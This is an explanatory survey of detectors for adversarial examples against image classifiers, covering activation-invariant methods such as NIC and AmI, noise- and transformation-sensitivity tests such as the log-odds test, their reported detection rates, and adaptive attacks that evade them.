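A defender can model the dependence between two layers directly instead of estimating their mutual information. Clean images of the same class tend to produce similar activations in each layer of a trained network, and these tend to lead to similar activations in the next layer. A regularity of this kind is an activation invariant. An adversarial image resembles one class, but the network labels it as another, so its activations must depart from the first class's pattern at some point. Several detectors learn such patterns from clean data and flag inputs that don't follow them.

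Each layer is a fixed function of the previous one for every input, so an attack cannot change the network's computation. Invariants hold on clean data because clean inputs produce only a small share of the possible activations. With the same weights, other inputs can produce combinations of activations that never occur on clean data.

### A two-layer example

Suppose the first layer of a small network passes on two positive inputs unchanged, as activations a₁ and a₂. The second layer computes

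b₁ = ReLU(a₁) and b₂ = ReLU(a₂ − a₁)

The network predicts class B if the score b₁ + 3b₂ exceeds 1, and class A otherwise. On clean inputs of both classes, a₂ is always smaller than a₁, so b₂ is zero. A linear fit to clean data therefore predicts b₁ = a₁ and b₂ = 0, which matches the second layer of clean inputs without error. The test statistic is the residual, the distance between the actual and predicted second layers.

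| Input | a₁, a₂ | b₁, b₂ | Predicted b₁, b₂ | Score | Class | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.6, 0 | 0.6, 0 | 0.6 | A | 0 |
| Each value changed by 0.2 | 0.4, 0.7 | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0 | 1.3 | B | 0.3 |
| One value changed by 0.5 | 1.1, 0.5 | 1.1, 0 | 1.1, 0 | 1.1 | B | 0 |

The attack in the second row activates b₂, which has a large weight in the score. Training did not reduce that weight, because b₂ was zero for every training input. The linear fit predicts that b₂ will be inactive, so the residual exposes the attack.

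The attack in the third row raises only a₁. It produces the same wrong answer, but the relation between the layers stays normal and the residual is zero. An attacker who ignores the detector can fool the network by changing each value by just over 0.14, while keeping the residual at zero takes a change of just over 0.4. If clean data were noisier and the defender had to tolerate residuals up to 0.1, just over 0.3 would be enough. The invariant therefore protects this input only if the perturbation budget is too small for an attack that also evades the detector.

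### Value and provenance invariants

In *NIC* (2019), Ma, Liu and colleagues took the idea of invariants from software security. (This is a different Ma from the one who proposed local intrinsic dimensionality with colleagues.) A security monitor can check that a program reaches each instruction only from permitted places and that its variables keep plausible values. Neural-network Invariant Checking (NIC) applies similar checks to a network's layers.

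Ma and colleagues argue that attacks work in two main ways. Some change which neurons in one layer activate which neurons in the next, a relation that they call provenance. Others leave this relation almost intact but give the active neurons unusual values. The defender builds a detector for both as follows:

1. Run clean training images through the network and record the activations of every layer.
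2. For each layer, train a model of its clean activations. This is the layer's value invariant.
3. Attach a new softmax layer to each hidden layer, and train it to predict the image's class from that layer's activations. The original weights stay fixed.
4. For each pair of consecutive layers, join the two sets of predicted class probabilities into one vector, and train a model of these vectors on clean images. This is the pair's provenance invariant.
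5. Train a final model on the outputs of all the others. It decides whether to flag an input.

A network with R hidden layers needs R value models, R − 1 provenance models and the final model, or 2R in total. A network with five hidden layers therefore needs ten models, in addition to the five softmax layers.

Step 3 keeps the provenance models small. One layer in the experiments had 802,816 neurons, far too many to model two such layers jointly, but with ten classes the two sets of probabilities contain only 20 numbers. Ma and colleagues give the example of a network that distinguishes birds, bats and dogs. An early layer may detect wings and teeth and suggest a bat, and the next layer may correct this to a bird. A change from dog to bird would be much less likely on clean images, so the provenance model should give it a low probability.

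Each model is a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around clean data without seeing any adversarial examples. Ma and colleagues modified it to output the probability that an input belongs inside the boundary. The boundary's shape strongly affects detection. On one MNIST network, NIC detected every attacked image with a Gaussian kernel, 79% to 99% with a polynomial kernel, depending on the attack, and at most 26% with a nearest-neighbour model. The comparison doesn't report false positive rates, and differences in those could explain some of the gap.

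### NIC's results

The tests covered 13 networks and 11 attacks. Seven attacks were ordinary perturbations, including FGSM, the basic iterative method and three versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack. The other four changed the lighting, added specks of dirt, covered part of the image with a rectangle, or applied a trigger patch. The trigger patch is not an adversarial example in the usual sense, because it works only on a network whose weights the attacker has modified in advance.

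| Images | False positive rate | Detection of the perturbation attacks |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.5% to 3.8% | 100% for every attack |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.8% and 4.2% | Above 90% for every attack |
| ImageNet | 7.2% to 14.6% | Above 90% for most attacks |

NIC detected all the images from the other four attacks, including patched photographs from the LFW face dataset. On ImageNet, its false positive rate in these tests reached 15.9%. LID detected an average of 93% of perturbation attacks on MNIST, 90% on CIFAR-10 and 82% on ImageNet. Each of NIC's detection rates was measured on only 100 adversarial images per attack and network, so a measured 100% is compatible with a true rate of about 97%.

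Value invariants did better than provenance invariants against most L∞ attacks, which change many pixels slightly and so shift activations throughout the first few layers. Provenance invariants did better against most L0 attacks, which change only a few pixels. Most activations then keep normal values, but the pixel changes are large enough to activate unusual neurons in later layers.

NIC also uses randomness to hinder attackers who know about the defense. Before training the invariant models, the defender applies functions such as random scaling and rounding to the activations. Different functions give different detectors, and the defender chooses among them at random for each input.

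Ma and colleagues tested this version, with a majority vote among three detectors, against an attacker with full knowledge. They modified the Carlini-Wagner attack to minimise the distances between the original and altered images, between their activations in every hidden layer, and between the predictions of the added softmax layers. The attack failed on every image when the constant that balances misclassification against distance stayed between 10⁻³ and 10⁶, the range used in LID's own test. Without that limit, it succeeded on 97% of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images.

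However, evasion was slow. Creating an adversarial image took about one second without a detector, 420 seconds with one and 1,200 seconds with three. The average L2 change was 3.98 on MNIST and 2.76 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, this equals changing every pixel value by about 13/255, more than the usual limit of 8/255. Ma and colleagues add that many of the images that evaded the detector were unrecognisable to people.

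A better attack might evade the detector more easily, because this one was more constrained than it needed to be. It pulled the activations of every layer towards those of the original image, including the last hidden layer, which largely determines the class, and this conflicts directly with misclassification. To pass the detector, an altered image only has to resemble some clean image, which could be from the wrong class.

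### Labels traced through the layers

Katzir and Elovici (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations Through Spatial Behavior in Activation Spaces*, reduce an image's activations at each layer to a single label. They reason that an adversarial image should lie near images of its true class in the early layers and near images of the wrong class in the final ones, so a late change of label would be a sign of attack.

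For each layer, their detector reduces the activations to at most 100 dimensions and finds the five nearest clean images. The most common class among these five is the layer's label, so an image passing through the network produces a sequence of labels. On clean images, the defender then estimates the probability pᵢ that the label changes between layer i − 1 and layer i. The test statistic is the log-likelihood of the observed changes:

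LL(x) = Σ [sᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

where sᵢ is 1 if the label changes at layer i and 0 otherwise. Suppose the probabilities of a change at three successive layers are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.02. A sequence that changes only at the first has a log-likelihood of −1.16, while one that changes only at the third has −4.65. The detector flags inputs whose log-likelihood is too low.

The statistic treats changes at different layers as independent and does not record which classes are involved, so a change from cat to dog counts the same as a change from cat to truck. NIC's provenance models keep the class information because they use the probabilities of all classes at both layers.

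Katzir and Elovici tested only the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack. Their detector's AUC was 0.91 on MNIST and 0.92 on CIFAR-10, or 0.95 on CIFAR-10 when they excluded images that the network misclassified. Misclassified images made up 6.3% of the clean CIFAR-10 images but 30% to 40% of the false alarms. Clean images that the network misclassifies also change label late in the network, so this invariant responds to ordinary errors as well as to attacks.

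The baseline comes from clean images alone, but the procedure for choosing the threshold uses examples of the same attack. Katzir and Elovici expected the nearest-neighbour step to block simple gradient attacks, because its output changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. They did not test an attacker who works around this, for instance by moving an image's activations towards those of chosen clean images.

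### Comparing the network with an altered copy

*Attacks Meet Interpretability* (Tao, Ma and colleagues, 2018) uses a different regularity, which is that a network recognises a clean face mainly through features people also use, such as the eyes, nose and mouth. Its detector, AmI, makes a copy of the network that relies more on neurons tied to these features. AmI flags an image if the original and the copy identify different people.

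To find neurons tied to the nose, for example, Tao and colleagues start with a photograph and replace its nose with noses from other people. They select as candidates the neurons whose activations change more than the median for their layer. They then paste the original nose into other faces and keep the candidates whose activations change no more than the median. Used alone, the first test would include neurons that respond to many things besides the nose, and the second would include neurons that respond to nothing in the face. A majority vote over ten photographs gives the final set, which has fewer than 20 neurons per layer for each feature.

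The copy strengthens these neurons and weakens others with unusually large activations. If v is the activation of one of the selected neurons, the copy replaces it with

v′ = 1.15v + (1 − exp(−(v − min) / 60σ))·v

where min and σ are the minimum and standard deviation of the selected activations in the layer. For another neuron whose activation exceeds the selected neurons' mean μ, it uses

v′ = exp(−(v − μ) / 100σ)·v

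The copy also trims the edges of some activation maps and stretches the remainder to the original size. It needs no further training.

On the face recognition network VGG-Face, AmI detected an average of 94% of images from seven kinds of attack and wrongly flagged 9.91% of clean images. It detected 97% to 98% of attacks with a visible patch and 85% of attacks that added specially patterned glasses. Feature squeezing, which compares predictions before and after simplifying an image's colours and details, detected 55% on average and wrongly flagged 23.32% of clean images.

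Most detections of localised attacks depended on weakening neurons. A copy that only strengthened neurons detected 8% to 19% of the patch and glasses attacks, although it wrongly flagged just 2.33% of clean images. When Tao and colleagues removed the neurons for one facial feature at a time, detection usually fell by less than five percentage points, but the false positive rate rose to between 18% and 27%. AmI therefore depends on the choice of features more than the detection rates alone suggest, although Tao and colleagues concluded from those rates that it is robust to this choice. They did not test an attacker who knows about the copy, but others later attacked AmI independently.

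### Recovering earlier layers from the last one

*A Few Large Shifts* proposes a more specific invariant. It assumes that harmless changes to an image grow at a similar rate from layer to layer, while adversarial ones grow sharply at a few points. Let dₖ be the squared change in layer k's activations, divided by the number of activations. The growth from that layer to the next is approximately

Aₖ = dₖ₊₁ / dₖ

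The researchers measured this growth in 12 combinations of dataset and network. For each layer, they set a limit three standard deviations above the mean for random crops, horizontal flips and random noise. On average, 3.6% of images with these harmless changes exceeded at least one limit, compared with 87.5% of attacked images. In the attacked images, the largest single step accounted for 70% of the total growth.

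Measuring growth this way requires the original image, which a defender does not have. The detector therefore uses two other scores, both fitted on clean data.

The first, Recovery Testing (RT), uses small networks that reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last hidden layer. The squared reconstruction error eₖ should be low on clean images. It grows if an attack changes an earlier layer in a way that the last layer's activations do not explain. For n recovered layers, the score is

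RT(x) = [log n − H(p)] · log[(1/n) Σ eₖ]

Here p is the softmax of the n errors and H(p) is its entropy. The first factor is zero when the errors are equal and grows as they become concentrated in one layer. The second factor measures their average size. With three layers, errors of 1, 1 and 4 give a score of 0.51.

This formula gives a score of zero for errors of 1, 1 and 1 and also for errors of 4, 4 and 4, so an attacker can lower the score by spreading a large error evenly across layers. If the average error is below 1, its logarithm is negative, so concentrating the errors can lower the score instead of raising it.

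The second score, Logit-layer Testing (LT), measures how stable the prediction is. The defender learns up to about six mild image transformations that change intermediate activations but leave predictions on clean images nearly the same. For each transformation, Δz is the average squared change in the intermediate activations. Δℓ is the squared distance between the probabilities for the transformed image and a vector with 1 for the originally predicted class and 0 for the others. The score is the average over all transformations of

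log[H(q)·Δℓ + c] − log[Δz + c]

where q is the vector of class probabilities for the original image and c is a small constant. LT is high if the prediction changes a lot while the activations change little. With two classes and a predicted probability that stays at 0.98, Δℓ is 0.0008, but if the probability falls to 0.4, Δℓ rises to 0.72. The entropy factor H(q) also matters: removing it reduced LT's AUC against PGD on CIFAR-10 from 0.986 to 0.594.

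To combine the scores, the defender finds each one's percentile among the scores of clean images and converts it to a standard normal value. The combined score, RLT, is the sum of the squares of these two values. If RT is at the 97.5th percentile of clean images and LT is at the median, the values are 1.96 and 0, and RLT is 3.84. An RT score at the 2.5th percentile gives the same result, so RLT also responds to unusually low scores. This partly makes up for RT's odd behaviour when errors are small.

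### Calibration, cost and detection

The defender divides clean data into three separate sets: one to train the reconstruction networks and transformations, one to rank the scores, and one to set the threshold. To limit false alarms to a share α, the defender sorts the n scores in the third set from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. A new clean image's score then exceeds the threshold with probability at most α, by the same ranking argument that bounds false alarms in two-sample tests.

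With 5,000 calibration images and a target of 5%, the measured false positive rate was 5.58%, which is within sampling error. With only 100 images, the rate had a standard deviation of two percentage points across calibration sets. The guarantee fails when clean images differ in kind from the calibration images. At the original threshold, the detector flagged 35% of images with added Gaussian noise and 79% of pixelated ones. Recalculating the threshold on images with the same corruption brought both rates back to about 5%.

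On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-110, the detector adds 2.59 million parameters, about 1.5 times as many as the network has. BEYOND, a 2024 detector that compares versions of an image using a separate pretrained network, adds 11.9 times as many. Smaller reconstruction networks reduced the overhead to 0.24 times the network's parameters and lowered the AUC by only 0.003 in a test on CIFAR-100 under PGD.

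The main detection tests used oblivious attacks. The perturbation budget was 0.05 for FGSM, 0.02 for PGD and 8/255 for most other attacks. Square Attack, the random search from AutoAttack, was run on its own.

| AUC | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, Square Attack | ImageNet, FGSM | ImageNet, PGD | ImageNet, Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.854 | 0.943 | 1.000 | 0.922 |
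| LT | 0.975 | 0.996 | 0.975 | 0.962 | 0.979 | 0.941 |
| RLT | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.960 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 0.912 |
| BEYOND | 0.989 | 0.992 | 0.993 | 0.976 | 0.963 | 0.955 |

RLT used a much smaller detector than BEYOND and did about as well overall. Fusing its two components did not always help, since RLT scored lower than either one alone against the Carlini-Wagner attack on ImageNet.

The near-perfect result for AutoAttack conflicts with another table in *A Few Large Shifts*. In that table, RLT detected 88.9% of AutoAttack images at a false positive rate of 5% and only 93.9% at 50%, with the same stated budget and the same kind of network. A detector with those rates cannot have an AUC above about 0.96. The two experiments must have differed, and the lower figures are more useful to an operator choosing a threshold.

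### Adaptive tests at 8/255

Detection rates alone can mislead when an attacker tries to evade the detector, because evasion may come at the cost of misclassification. *A Few Large Shifts* therefore reports system robust accuracy. Among images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, it is

RA = 1 − (share that are both misclassified and not flagged)

The system succeeds on an image if the classifier labels it correctly or the detector flags it. Like a true positive rate, this success rate means little without the false positive rate.

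The main adaptive attack is a version of PGD that takes 50 steps and minimises

−L(x + δ, y) + λ·RLT(x + δ)

where L is the classification loss and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to evasion. Ranking the scores blocks gradients, so the attack replaces that step with a smooth approximation when it computes them. The last row below is a baseline for comparison, a detector that flags images at random while the classifier gets every attacked image wrong.

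| System robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 5% false positives | 25% false positives | 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.25 | 23.4% | 54.3% | 74.8% |
| λ = 0.5 | 22.6% | 51.2% | 73.0% |
| λ = 1 | 20.7% | 44.5% | 68.5% |
| Flagging at random | 5% | 25% | 50% |

At a false positive rate of 5%, nearly four in five attacks succeeded. The detector did better than random flagging, but far worse than its results against oblivious attacks suggest. At a false positive rate of 25%, accuracy fell by about ten points as λ rose from 0.25 to 1, the largest value tested, so a larger λ might have produced a stronger attack. The paper lists stronger optimisation and more restarts as future work.

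A second attack, Orthogonal-PGD, removes the need to choose λ by adjusting the gradients for misclassification and evasion so that they interfere less with each other. At a false positive rate of 5%, the system's robust accuracy under this attack was 33.7% with RLT and 13.8% with BEYOND. With a smaller budget of 0.01, BEYOND did better, at 88.4% compared with 75.4% for RLT.

Whether fusion makes evasion harder depends on the attack. Under Orthogonal-PGD at a false positive rate of 50%, RLT kept 80.8% accuracy, compared with about 56% for either component alone. Under the weighted attack at the same rate, RT alone kept 75.6% when the attacker targeted it directly, compared with 68.5% for RLT.

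Combining the detector with a classifier trained on adversarial examples raised the system's robust accuracy to more than 93% at a false positive rate of 5%. Part of this comes from the classifier, which resists many attacks without a detector. In a separate test of such classifiers, the most robust one was 55.9% accurate under attack on its own and 83.1% accurate with the detector.

The system also kept 97.6% accuracy under SimBA, an attack that queries the classifier up to 1,000 times and uses no gradients. The researchers ran it to check whether misleading gradients had made the detector look robust. But SimBA never queried the detector's score, so the result is little evidence of how easily an attacker could evade the detector without gradients.

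They also measured whether fooling the classifier and lowering RT require opposite changes to the image. On 1,000 successful PGD images, the median cosine between the two directions of change was −0.76, where −1 means exactly opposite, and it was negative for 99.8% of images. This indicates that the two goals conflict strongly, but only for small changes to images that PGD had already found. In the two-layer example, the same cosine is −0.98 at the detected input (0.4, 0.7), yet the input (1.1, 0.5) fools the network with a residual of zero.

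## How activations and outputs respond to added noise

A defender without the unaltered original can compare an input with noisy copies of itself. If random noise that hardly affects the network's output on clean images changes its output on this input, the input may be adversarial. USAD applies this idea to batches by comparing the covariance of features under noise, and *A Few Large Shifts* applies it by measuring how stable predictions are under learned transformations. Other detectors rely entirely on this idea and judge one input at a time.

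### Why an adversarial input may be unstable

An attack that minimises the perturbation is designed to alter an image only enough to change its class. The Carlini-Wagner attack with a margin of zero therefore stops just past the decision boundary, where two classes have almost equal logits, whereas on most clean images one logit is much larger than the others.

With two classes, softmax converts the difference between the logits into a probability p, which changes with that difference at the rate p(1 − p). The rate is 0.24 when p is 0.6 and 0.001 when p is 0.999, so the same small shift in the logits changes a borderline prediction about 240 times as much as a confident one. *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?* (Li, Wang and Wu, 2020) shows that sensitivity rises towards the decision boundary in a toy network with two inputs, and uses this effect to detect L2 attacks.

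Closeness to the boundary does not by itself explain why random noise would carry an image back across it. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies 0.3 away from a CIFAR-10 image, and the defender adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 to all 3,072 pixel values. The noise has a total length of about 1.7, but it typically moves the image only about 0.03 towards or away from the boundary. Crossing would take a move of more than nine standard deviations. Noise of this size can carry the image across a boundary that far away only if the boundary curves around the image.

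A Taylor expansion, which Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, use to study instability, makes the role of curvature explicit. For a small noise vector η,

f(x + η) ≈ f(x) + ηᵀ∇f(x) + ½ ηᵀHη

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixels. If the noise has mean zero and standard deviation s, the gradient term averages to zero over many noisy copies. The average change is then ½s² times the sum of the eigenvalues of H, which are the curvatures along its main directions. A test that averages over noise therefore responds to curvature, not to slope. (The logits of a ReLU network consist of flat pieces, so for them curvature means the bending between pieces within the range of the noise.)

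### Measured gradients and curvature

Dziedzic and Krishnan computed Hessians for a ResNet-18 on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images. On average, the eigenvalues were about ten times as large for adversarial images as for the originals. For 99% of clean images, the class with the smallest gradient was the correct class, which the network had predicted. After a Carlini-Wagner attack with a margin of zero, the predicted class had the smallest gradient for 1% of images. Both differences may partly reflect the network's lower confidence on adversarial images, since softmax flattens the output wherever one class is far ahead.

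Noise can also reverse such attacks. Dziedzic and Krishnan tuned PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack to make the smallest possible changes, which reduced accuracy to 0%. Adding noise or compressing the image restored accuracy to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet, compared with 93.6% and 76.1% on clean images. The amount of noise or compression mattered much more than the kind.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the curvature of decision boundaries in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, using 50 CIFAR-10 test images. The boundary had higher mean curvature between a test image and an adversarial image than between two test images. Training on adversarial examples flattened the boundary in both places, so instability under noise is probably a weaker sign of an adversarial example in networks trained that way.

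### The log-odds test

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, turned noise sensitivity into a test on the logits. Let y be the class that the network predicts for x, and z any other class. The difference between their logits is

f_yz(x) = f_z(x) − f_y(x)

which is negative because y has the larger logit. Noise changes the difference by

g_yz(x, η) = f_yz(x + η) − f_yz(x)

If x is really an altered image of class z, noise should partly undo the alteration and raise the difference by an unusual amount. The test works as follows:

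1. For each pair of classes, the defender adds noise to clean training images of class y and records the mean μ_yz and standard deviation σ_yz of the change.
2. For a new input, the defender averages the change over many noisy copies, subtracts μ_yz and divides by σ_yz. The result is the standardised score ḡ_yz(x).
3. The defender flags the input if, for any class z, the score reaches that pair's threshold τ_yz:

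max over z ≠ y of [ḡ_yz(x) − τ_yz] ≥ 0

The test also predicts the original class, by picking the class that exceeds its threshold by the most. Roth and colleagues used uniform, Bernoulli and Gaussian noise at several strengths, with 256 noisy copies for each, and took a majority vote. Using a single well-chosen kind of noise and fewer copies was about ten times faster and reduced performance only a little.

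### An example with three classes

Suppose a network that distinguishes cats, dogs and trucks labels two images as dogs, one suspect and one clean. The suspect image has logits of 4.0 for cat, 6.0 for dog and 1.0 for truck, which become 5.0, 5.2 and 0.5 when averaged over noisy copies of the image. The clean image's logits change from 2.0, 7.0 and 0.5 to 2.2, 6.8 and 0.4.

| | Suspect: cat minus dog | Suspect: truck minus dog | Clean: cat minus dog | Clean: truck minus dog |
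|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | −2.0 | −5.0 | −5.0 | −6.5 |
| Average with noise | −0.2 | −4.7 | −4.6 | −6.4 |
| Change | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Mean change for clean dogs | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation for clean dogs | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Standardised score | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Threshold | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The suspect image passes the threshold for cat, so the test flags it and predicts cat as the original class. The clean image stays below both thresholds. Standardising by class pair matters because noise shifts the balance between cat and dog more easily than between truck and dog. A change of 0.7 would give an ordinary score of 0.8 for cat but an extreme one of 3.0 for truck.

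Even with noise, the suspect image's largest average logit is still the one for dog, so classifying noisy copies would not correct the error. Roth and colleagues likewise found in practice that noise raised the probability of the original class faster than that of any other class, but never enough to make it the most probable. Dziedzic and Krishnan recovered most labels with noise alone because their attacks made the smallest possible changes, whereas Roth and colleagues used PGD with a budget of 8/255.

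### Detection rates and what the proofs cover

| Images and network | Attack | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | PGD, 8/255 | 99.1% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, seven layers | PGD, 8/255 | 95.0% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10, four layers | PGD, 8/255 | 93.8% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, seven layers | PGD with an L2 budget | 96.1% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10, seven layers | Carlini-Wagner | 91.6% | 4.8% |
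| ImageNet, five networks | PGD, 2/255 | 99.6% to 99.9% | 0.3% to 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | PGD averaged over noise | 71.4% | 4.5% |

Roth and colleagues summarise their CIFAR-10 result as a true positive rate of 99% at a false positive rate below 1%, but only the largest of the three networks reached this. The last row shows their own adaptive attack, which computes each PGD step from the loss averaged over 100 noisy copies, so that the image is still misclassified when noise is added. The test missed more than a quarter of these images. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports that later attackers used PGD with a custom objective to expose flaws in the test.

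The three propositions in *The Odds are Odd* establish less than the abstract's claim that the paper gives conditions under which detection is guaranteed to be effective. They concern the features φ(x) in the last hidden layer, from which the network computes each logit as f_z(x) = w_z·φ(x), where w_z is the weight vector for class z. Let y* be the correct class.

- If the attacker could change the features directly, the most efficient way to raise class z over y* would be to move them along w_z − w_y*.
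- Any feature change Δφ that switches the prediction from y* to y satisfies (w_y − w_y*)·Δφ ≥ 0. Before the attack, the product of w_y − w_y* with the features is at most zero, and afterwards it is at least zero, so the change cannot be negative.
- A small enough step in pixel space, computed from the network's derivatives, brings the features closer to a chosen target, as long as the step moves them at least partly in the right direction.

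The propositions describe which way an attack pushes the features, but they don't cover noise, and the test also needs noise to push the features back. Roth and colleagues conjecture that it does so for common attacks and support this with experiments. The test is therefore guaranteed to detect an attack only if noise reverses enough of the attack's effect. They leave open which kinds of network behave this way and whether anyone can certify it for a given network.

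PGD images lay slightly farther from the nearest decision boundary than natural images did, with average L2 distances of 0.37 and 0.27. This rules out closeness to the boundary as the explanation for how adversarial images respond to noise. Roth and colleagues propose instead that an adversarial image sits in a narrow cone surrounded by the original class. The boundary of such a cone is strongly curved, which fits the Taylor expansion better than closeness does. The adversarial image was also about 13 times closer to its original than to any other image in the dataset, so they expected random movement to favour the original class over others.

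### Image transformations in place of noise

A horizontal flip or a slight zoom changes nearly every pixel of a photograph but not what it shows. *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich, 2019) compares the class probabilities F(x) for an image with those for its transformed version t(x). The score is D(F(x)‖F(t(x))), where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, also used in Miller and colleagues' detector.

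Suppose a network gives two classes probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02. If a flip changes these to 0.95 and 0.05, the score is 0.01, but if it changes them to 0.4 and 0.6, the score is 0.81. The detector flags inputs whose score exceeds a threshold. It needs only one extra pass through the network, while the main version of the log-odds test needs hundreds. However, the score does not indicate the original class.

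Against oblivious, untargeted Carlini-Wagner attacks, flipping the image gave AUCs of 0.936 and 0.976 on two CIFAR-10 networks and 0.966 on ImageNet. A 5% zoom did almost as well, and changing the brightness curve did slightly worse. Flipping works even on networks trained with flipped images. Bahat and colleagues suggest that such training teaches a network to label both versions of an image correctly, but doesn't force it to give them the same probabilities. The score also rises, though less sharply, for clean images the network misclassifies, so some of the clean images it flags are ordinary errors.

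An attacker who knew the detector evaded it less often when the detector used a lower softmax temperature T, the number by which it divides the logits before computing probabilities. Bahat and colleagues ran targeted attacks on ImageNet with a threshold that flags 1% of clean images. At the usual T = 1, the attack evaded the detector on 93% to 100% of images, depending on the transformation. At a temperature of about 0.15, which makes the score depend mostly on the few top classes, evasion fell to between 53% and 84%. The largest pixel change also rose, from an average of about 12/255 for an attacker unaware of the detector to between 32/255 and 51/255. Untargeted attacks needed a change of only about 20/255, which people do not easily notice.

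*Detecting Adversarial Examples Through Image Transformation* (Tian et al., 2018) found a similar gap with rotations and shifts. Its detector caught nearly 99% of oblivious attacks but only around 70% of white-box attacks, even with randomly chosen transformations. *AEGIS* (2026) adds that most detectors of this kind use only a few measures of instability and ignore what the image depicts, so they can miss manipulations that fit its content.

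### Moving the boundary instead of the input

The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID) changes the classifier instead of the input. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples from Sensitivity Inconsistency of Spatial-Transform Domain*, Tian, Zhou and colleagues (2021) assume that adversarial examples lie near strongly curved parts of the decision boundary, while clean images lie away from them. A small shift in the boundary should therefore change the classifier's prediction for an adversarial example but not for a clean image.

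To shift the boundary, SID adds a second network, the dual classifier, which has the same structure as the original but first passes the image through a weighted wavelet transform that separates coarse shapes from fine detail. An attacker normally designs a perturbation for a network that reads pixels, so the perturbation should work less well on one that reads wavelet coefficients. According to *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021), SID measures the inconsistency between the two classifiers and flags the input if it exceeds a threshold. MIAED also compares two classifiers, but checks only whether they choose the same class.

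Tian and colleagues report that their method detects adversarial examples on ResNet and VGG networks better than local intrinsic dimensionality, Mahalanobis distance and feature squeezing, especially when the perturbations are small. This fits their explanation, since a small perturbation cannot move an example as far from the decision boundary.

Measurements of boundary curvature give the premise some support. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) had already found that the boundary's average curvature tends to differ in sign near natural and perturbed images, and built a detector on the difference. Paiton and colleagues measured higher curvature next to adversarial images, which also supports the premise. But adversarial training flattens the boundary, so a dual classifier may reveal less when the protected network was trained that way.

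### A test on radiological images

Noise tests remain in use because they are easy to add to a finished system. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) applies one to chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs. In each case, the network classifies the image as healthy or diseased, so its only output is a probability, the sigmoid of a single logit.

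Their detector adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, records how far the output moves, and takes the median of eight repetitions. The threshold is

θ = 2 · std(t)

where t stands for the differences between the outputs for clean images and for their noisy copies. If those differences have a standard deviation of 0.04, the threshold is 0.08, and an image whose output falls from 0.93 to 0.35 under noise is well above it. For normally distributed differences, the rule would flag about 5% of clean images.

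The experiments covered three networks and four attacks. One of the attacks, DeepFool, looks for the shortest path to the decision boundary. The other three, including PGD, used perturbation settings between 0.001 and 0.01. The rates below are averages over the nine combinations of network and dataset.

| Attack | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 93.1% | 3.5% |
| Basic iterative | 95.1% | 3.1% |
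| PGD | 95.6% | 3.1% |
| DeepFool | 95.4% | 2.5% |
| All four | 94.8% | 3.0% |

True positive rates for individual combinations ranged from 81.7% to 99.8%. The averages exclude failed attacks and images that the network misclassified before the attack. On all 624 chest X-rays in the test set, with failed attacks included and a threshold chosen by hand, one network's detector flagged 86.1% of attacked images and 3.0% of clean ones. Restricting the test to the 429 images that the network classified most confidently raised detection to 98.0%. The 86.1% figure somewhat understates the detector's value because it includes attacks that did not change the diagnosis.

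The attacks tested are unusually easy for this detector to catch because Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska stopped each one as soon as the image changed class. This leaves the image close to the decision boundary, where noise has a larger effect on the sigmoid output. A fall of 1 in the logit, from 0.5 to −0.5, lowers the output by 0.24, whereas a fall from 5 to 4 lowers it by only 0.01. An attacker who continued until the network was confident could therefore keep the output change below the detection threshold, even if noise shifted the logit by the same amount. The researchers describe the detector as resistant to adaptive attacks because noise is hard to design around, but they do not test one. An obvious one to test is the attack of Roth and colleagues, which averages the loss over noisy copies.

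### Adversarial inputs that stay stable

The definition of an adversarial example does not require it to be unstable. Dziedzic and Krishnan attribute the sensitivity they measured to the optimisation that produces adversarial examples, and an attacker can optimise for a different objective.

They demonstrated this by adding more and more Gaussian noise to attacked ImageNet images. The prediction moved from the wrong class to the original one, and then to unrelated classes as the noise overwhelmed the image. They call the range of noise levels that restores the correct label the recovery window. This window was wide for the smallest perturbations, narrowed as the attack moved farther from the original image, and closed while the perturbation was still invisible to people. A defender can't just add stronger noise, because it also disrupts clean images. Uniform noise of up to 0.03 lowered clean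 accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.6% to 92.6%, but noise of up to 0.1 lowered it to 70.7%.

An adversarial input can be unstable even when the network classifies it with high confidence. When Bahat and colleagues raised the Carlini-Wagner margin from 0 to 8 on ImageNet, detectors based on dropout or the largest softmax probability became much worse, but a detector based on flipping the image still had an AUC close to 1. In Roth and colleagues' tests, PGD images were farther from the decision boundary than natural images but still easy to detect. An image can be far inside the wrong class in one direction and still be close to the original class in many others.

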